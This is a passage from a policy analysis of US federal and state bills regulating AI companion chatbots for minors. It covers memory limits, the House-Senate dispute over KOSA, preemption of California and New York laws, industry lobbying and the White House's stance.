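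Markey's bill could change AI companions considerably without a ban. It would limit their memory to 30 days by default, though parents could extend this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). A character that forgot everything a teenager had said more than a month earlier would be less able to simulate a long relationship. The plaintiffs' lawyers suing OpenAI list ChatGPT's memory for intimate details among its defects, so the limit addresses one of their complaints. But a harmful conversation can happen within a month, and Jane Doe's son could have received the message about self-injury even with this limit.

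Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026) reports that Cruz argued during the debate that parents should be able to keep chatbot memory for longer than 30 days, because a chatbot that remembers is better at teaching a language. Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was risky for children. The committee kept the 30-day default and let parents extend it, which seems a sensible compromise. It also removed a provision that would have let individuals sue companies for violations, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a statement from EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill.

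The Commerce Committee split 15-13 on party lines over a fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography sites to check ages. The committee will have to vote again because too few senators attended in person. All of its Democrats opposed the bill, even though the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law and every Democrat on the Judiciary Committee had voted in April for the GUARD Act, which also requires age checks. Cantwell said only that she couldn't support the bill "as written today," so Democrats may have objected to its details. Still, the vote is a reason to doubt that Democratic support for the GUARD Act's age checks would survive a long floor debate.

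### The dispute between the House and Senate

The House passed its package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, by 267 to 117 on June 29. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package lacks a duty of care, which senators consider essential. A duty of care would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. The package's chatbot section is the SAFE BOTS Act. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* described the act's main requirements at the committee stage.

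The dispute is mostly about social media, but it could hold up the chatbot rules because the House put both in one package. A week before the vote, Blumenthal called the revised House version of KOSA "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Blackburn said at the August markup that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" it. The two chambers planned to begin negotiating in the fall, according to Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026), but there is no sign yet of a final agreement.

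Those talks are another possible way for the GUARD Act to become law, because its sponsors Blumenthal and Blackburn also lead the Senate's work on KOSA. They could ask the House to accept the companion ban as part of a deal. But that would use some of their bargaining power, and they have worked on KOSA for much longer. The House has already approved mild chatbot rules, so negotiators looking for common ground would probably start with disclosures and breaks.

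### State laws and the fight over preemption

States have moved faster than Congress. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to ITIF. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a vacuum left by Congress.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is the best-known state law on companion chatbots, and it lets minors use them. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users of any age and refer them to crisis services. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom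 signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots.

New York's law on companion chatbots, in effect since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. The reminder applies to adults too, unlike California's three-hour rule. Washington's 2026 law adds limits on emotional relationships between companion chatbots and minors.

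Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law on the same subject, either because Congress says so expressly or because a court finds that the two conflict. The GUARD Act is mostly written to avoid preemption. It would not affect any state law that is "at least as protective of users" of AI chatbots as the federal rules, so it would set a minimum that states could exceed. If a state barred minors from general assistants as well as companions, it could keep enforcing that ban. But a state could not let parents approve a companion for a 15-year-old, because the federal ban would still apply to the company.

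The phrase "at least as protective" is less clear when a state law is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Suppose a companion shows sexually explicit images to a 15-year-old in California, and her family sues under SB 243. The company could argue that the clause doesn't protect SB 243, because California lets minors use companions and the GUARD Act doesn't. The family could point out that, unlike the GUARD Act, SB 243 gives them a right to sue and requires reminders that the committee removed from the federal bill.

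The family would probably win either way. The GUARD Act has no clause canceling weaker state laws, and a company can easily obey both by keeping minors off its companion chatbots and following California's rules for everyone else. But the company could use the argument to delay the case. The sponsors could prevent this by amending the bill to preserve any state requirement that a company can follow without breaking the federal law.

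ITIF warns that a patchwork of state laws could complicate compliance and still fail to protect children. The GUARD Act would simplify compliance for companion apps, because a company with no minors on its app would rarely need to apply state rules about minors there. It would not create the single national standard that many companies want, and state laws would still vary for adults and for general assistants.

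The clause controls only how the GUARD Act affects state law, so it can't protect SB 243 from a different federal statute. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a broader AI bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If Congress passed both bills, state chatbot laws would survive only if the broader one also exempted them.

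In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Blackburn and others objected that it would endanger state protections for children. The moratorium offered little federal regulation in return, so senators might accept preemption more readily if they thought the federal rules were stronger.

### Lobbying and the White House

The industry has consistently and publicly opposed most of these bills, including the ones that rely on parents. Before the August markup, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, wrote to the Commerce Committee opposing KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. It argued that parents should remain the main influence on children's online habits and that the bills would replace parents' judgment with "prescriptive federal mandates," Broadband Breakfast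 reported.

That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but a weaker one to the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to give parents more control. The association can prefer voluntary tools to mandatory ones without contradicting itself. But senators who reject the GUARD Act because they want parents to decide should not expect the industry to support their alternative.

NetChoice opposed the GUARD Act before its markup and has lobbied against the Senate's version of KOSA. Its vice president, Amy Bos, said safety comes from giving parents tools and "partnering with industry to root out bad actors," Birnbaum reported. In the states, Google has helped write chatbot safety laws while seeking exemptions, according to McQue.

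Lobbyists' private statements to senators about the GUARD Act are much harder to document. Federal disclosure reports list the bills a company lobbied on and its total lobbying spending, but companies don't have to report whether they supported or opposed a bill. Hawley and Blumenthal's accounts of intense industry pressure are plausible given the public letters, but don't show that lobbying is why the bill hasn't reached the floor. A crowded calendar, the competing bills and the House's reluctance could also explain the delay.

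The White House appears to have taken no public position on the GUARD Act, but President Trump has generally been hostile to AI regulation. On September 14 he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax in a social media post that Solender quoted. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. His tone softened a little in early November, when, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

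Those statements are weak evidence of what Trump would do with a bill about children. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt them. The order told the advisers not to propose preempting state child-safety laws, but it didn't exempt those laws from the lawsuits. The GUARD Act's clause on state laws fits that instruction fairly well, though its ban on a whole category of products for minors is less consistent with the administration's preference for light regulation.
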